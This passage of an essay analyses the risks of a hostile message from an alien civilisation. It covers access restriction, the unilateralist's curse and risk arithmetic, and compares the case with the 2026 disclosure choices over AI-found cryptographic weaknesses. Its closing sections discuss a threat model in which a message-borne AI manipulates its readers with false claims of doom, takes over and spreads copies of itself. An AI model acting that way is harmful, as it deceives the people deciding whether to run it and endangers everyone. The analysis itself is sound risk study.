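Garrett describes a dispute about this danger. Wisian and Traphagan argued in 2020 that governments might try to monopolise contact with an alien civilisation, and recommended stronger security at SETI facilities. Wright, Haramia and Swiney replied in 2023 that such a monopoly was unlikely and that sharing the data would protect people better than secrecy.

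Garrett also favours openness, but he notices a gap in this reply. A message with useful content can be worth fighting over even if everyone has a copy, because the first to decode it can exploit it before the rest. Companies might join the race to decode it. Some have the necessary computers and AI systems, and a few have their own networks of ground stations, but none would have to disclose what it found. Publishing the signal removes the fear that a rival has received something you haven't, but there is still a reward for being first, which may encourage people to skip safety checks.

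Publication also can't be undone, which is a good reason for a short delay while nobody understands the content. Garrett still thinks secrecy is riskier than disclosure, because independent access lets scientists catch faulty instruments, interference and self-serving interpretations. If only one government had the cancer message and claimed that the message named a rival state as an enemy, nobody else could check, and that government would become a second untrusted source for everyone else.

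### Ten thousand readers

The best argument for restricting access is that the more groups have the message, the more likely it is that at least one of them will run its program. Suppose 10,000 groups have the message, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of running the program. The chance that they all refrain is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.0045%, so the chance that at least one runs it is about 99.995%.

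| Groups with the message | Chance that someone runs it, at 0.1% per group | Chance that someone runs it, at 0.001% per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

In the middle column, restricting the message to ten groups would reduce the risk to 1%, but only if the restriction held. With a 20% chance of a leak to all 10,000 groups, the total risk would be about 21%, nearly all of it from the leak.

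The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. Suppose instead that they share a rule against running alien programs, and that this rule has a 99% chance of restraining everyone. If the rule fails, each group has a 10% chance of running the program. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone runs the program is now only about 1%. A rule that everybody respected could therefore reduce the risk as much as restricting the message to ten groups, and the academy could adopt one without limiting who sees the message. But one group ignoring the rule would be enough to defeat it.

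More readers also make it more likely that somebody will discover a trap. If each of the 10,000 groups had a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw in the molecule, somebody would almost certainly find it. This would help only if they warned the others in time and were believed. A warning is more likely to arrive before a laboratory finishes making a drug than before somebody runs a program, which may take minutes.

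Well-meaning people can be a risk as well as reckless ones. If any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of the action, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

Suppose the program is harmful, and each of five careful laboratories has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each may act alone, the chance that at least one runs the program is 67%. If they act only on a majority vote, the chance falls to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it to 0.03%, but would also make them more likely to reject a beneficial program. If each laboratory had a 20% chance of wrongly judging such a program harmful, they would reject it about two times in three. Voting helps less against a manipulative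 source, because the same message could mislead several laboratories at once.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to publication. One astronomer who considers a message harmless can release it to everybody, and those who disagree can't take it back.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026, when their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. The findings were useful to people who design codes, but potentially to people who want to break them too.

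Anthropic published some of its results in full. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. At the end of November, the company released results on lattice cryptography, which is also meant to resist quantum computers. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that the results included a method that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems behind this newer kind of protection, rather than those that protect data today.

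By contrast, the companies restricted access to another set of findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said publicly that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat, and did not affect the new standards for resisting quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms.

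The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted tighter limits, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). At that point, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. Two days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

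The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing such research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her argument in their statement and added that early discovery gives defenders time to act. The circumstances support her, since two companies found weaknesses separately, and VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. If several companies can get this far at about the same time, others probably can too.

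Her argument is stronger against a pause in research than against withholding the methods. A delay can be useful even if rivals eventually make the same discovery, as long as defenders replace the weak systems first. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for replacing their own weak systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. But data that an attacker has already copied would remain exposed, because it is still written in the old code.

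Restriction also left the public unable to judge the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts two official notices from December 2. In one, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some time away, though outsiders could not check.

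A certificate can sometimes solve this problem. If a company could factor a large number that nobody else could, it could publish the factors to prove its ability without revealing its method. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, so they may have had no such certificate to publish.

The choice of trusted readers matters too. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that others didn't know about. A government with exclusive access to the cancer message would face the same temptation if the message also explained how to make a disease worse.

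The companies had advantages that the discoverers of an alien signal would lack. They controlled the models and decided which employees could see the results. They could also tell the public to adopt the new standards without explaining the weakness. The discoverers could not stop the transmitter from repeating its message, and might not know of any defence.

### Whether to read at all

Destroying one copy of a complex message, as Hippke and Learned suggest for readers who will accept no risk, achieves little if the signal repeats, because others can record it. A careful group that refused to read the message would leave the work to less careful ones. A group could decide for everyone whether to read the message only if it had the sole recording of a signal that never repeated.

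One writer on existential risk thought it 99% likely that at least one of several counterarguments shows the danger from SETI as a whole to be minimal. If they all fail, the writer guessed, there is a 10% to 20% chance that SETI will cause human extinction within the next thousand years. Multiplying this by the 1% chance that they all fail gives a 0.1% to 0.2% risk of extinction.

One counterargument is that a civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after its signals, so at any given time few planets would have received the signals but not yet the senders. At 99% of the speed of light, it would occupy 97% of the volume that its earliest signals had reached, and at 90% it would occupy 73%. A second counterargument is that astronomers would probably have noticed such a large civilisation, and a third is that a determined sender could have made its signal impossible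 to miss.

The estimate depends heavily on whether these three arguments are independent. If they were, and each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.8%, close to the writer's 1%. But the first two rely on the same ideas about how civilisations expand. If all three were either right or wrong together, the chance would be 20%, and the total risk would be 2% to 4%. A critic who thought it nearly impossible to send a working program to strangers put the risk at trillionths of a percent. With no confirmed signal to study, estimates can differ by a factor of about a hundred billion.

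The estimate also covers a thousand years in which a message might never arrive, so it understates the risk to somebody who has received one. The risk once a message has arrived is the total risk divided by the chance of receiving a message. If that chance were 1%, a total risk of 0.1% to 0.2% would mean a 10% to 20% chance of extinction after a message arrived. Someone who considers SETI quite safe can therefore still have good reason to fear a particular message.

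Turchin describes a case in which people should run an AI sent in a message despite the danger. Suppose 99% of civilisations like ours destroy themselves, and the message offers an AI that has a 50% chance of saving humanity and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Running the AI would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 50%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on humanity's chance of surviving by itself. If that were 90%, the same gamble would reduce it to 50%. The 50% chance of rescue is also hard to justify from Turchin's other assumptions. He estimates that a civilisation taken over by a hostile message would transmit about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If there were one such civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, half of all signals would be honest. If there were a thousand, only about 0.1% would be honest, and running the program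 would reduce a 1% chance of survival to at most 0.1%.

His calculation also counts only human lives, but in his scenario a hostile program would use Earth to transmit more copies of itself, which would endanger other civilisations too.

A manipulative source could make the gamble look better by persuading people that they were doomed without its help. Turchin himself lists a warning about an unknown enemy as possible bait. Readers should therefore estimate their chances of survival before they open the message, and give little weight to anything in it that lowers the estimate. They could also keep the recording as a last resort, although a sudden catastrophe might leave them no time to use it. But if thousands of groups had copies, the most pessimistic group could take the gamble for everyone.
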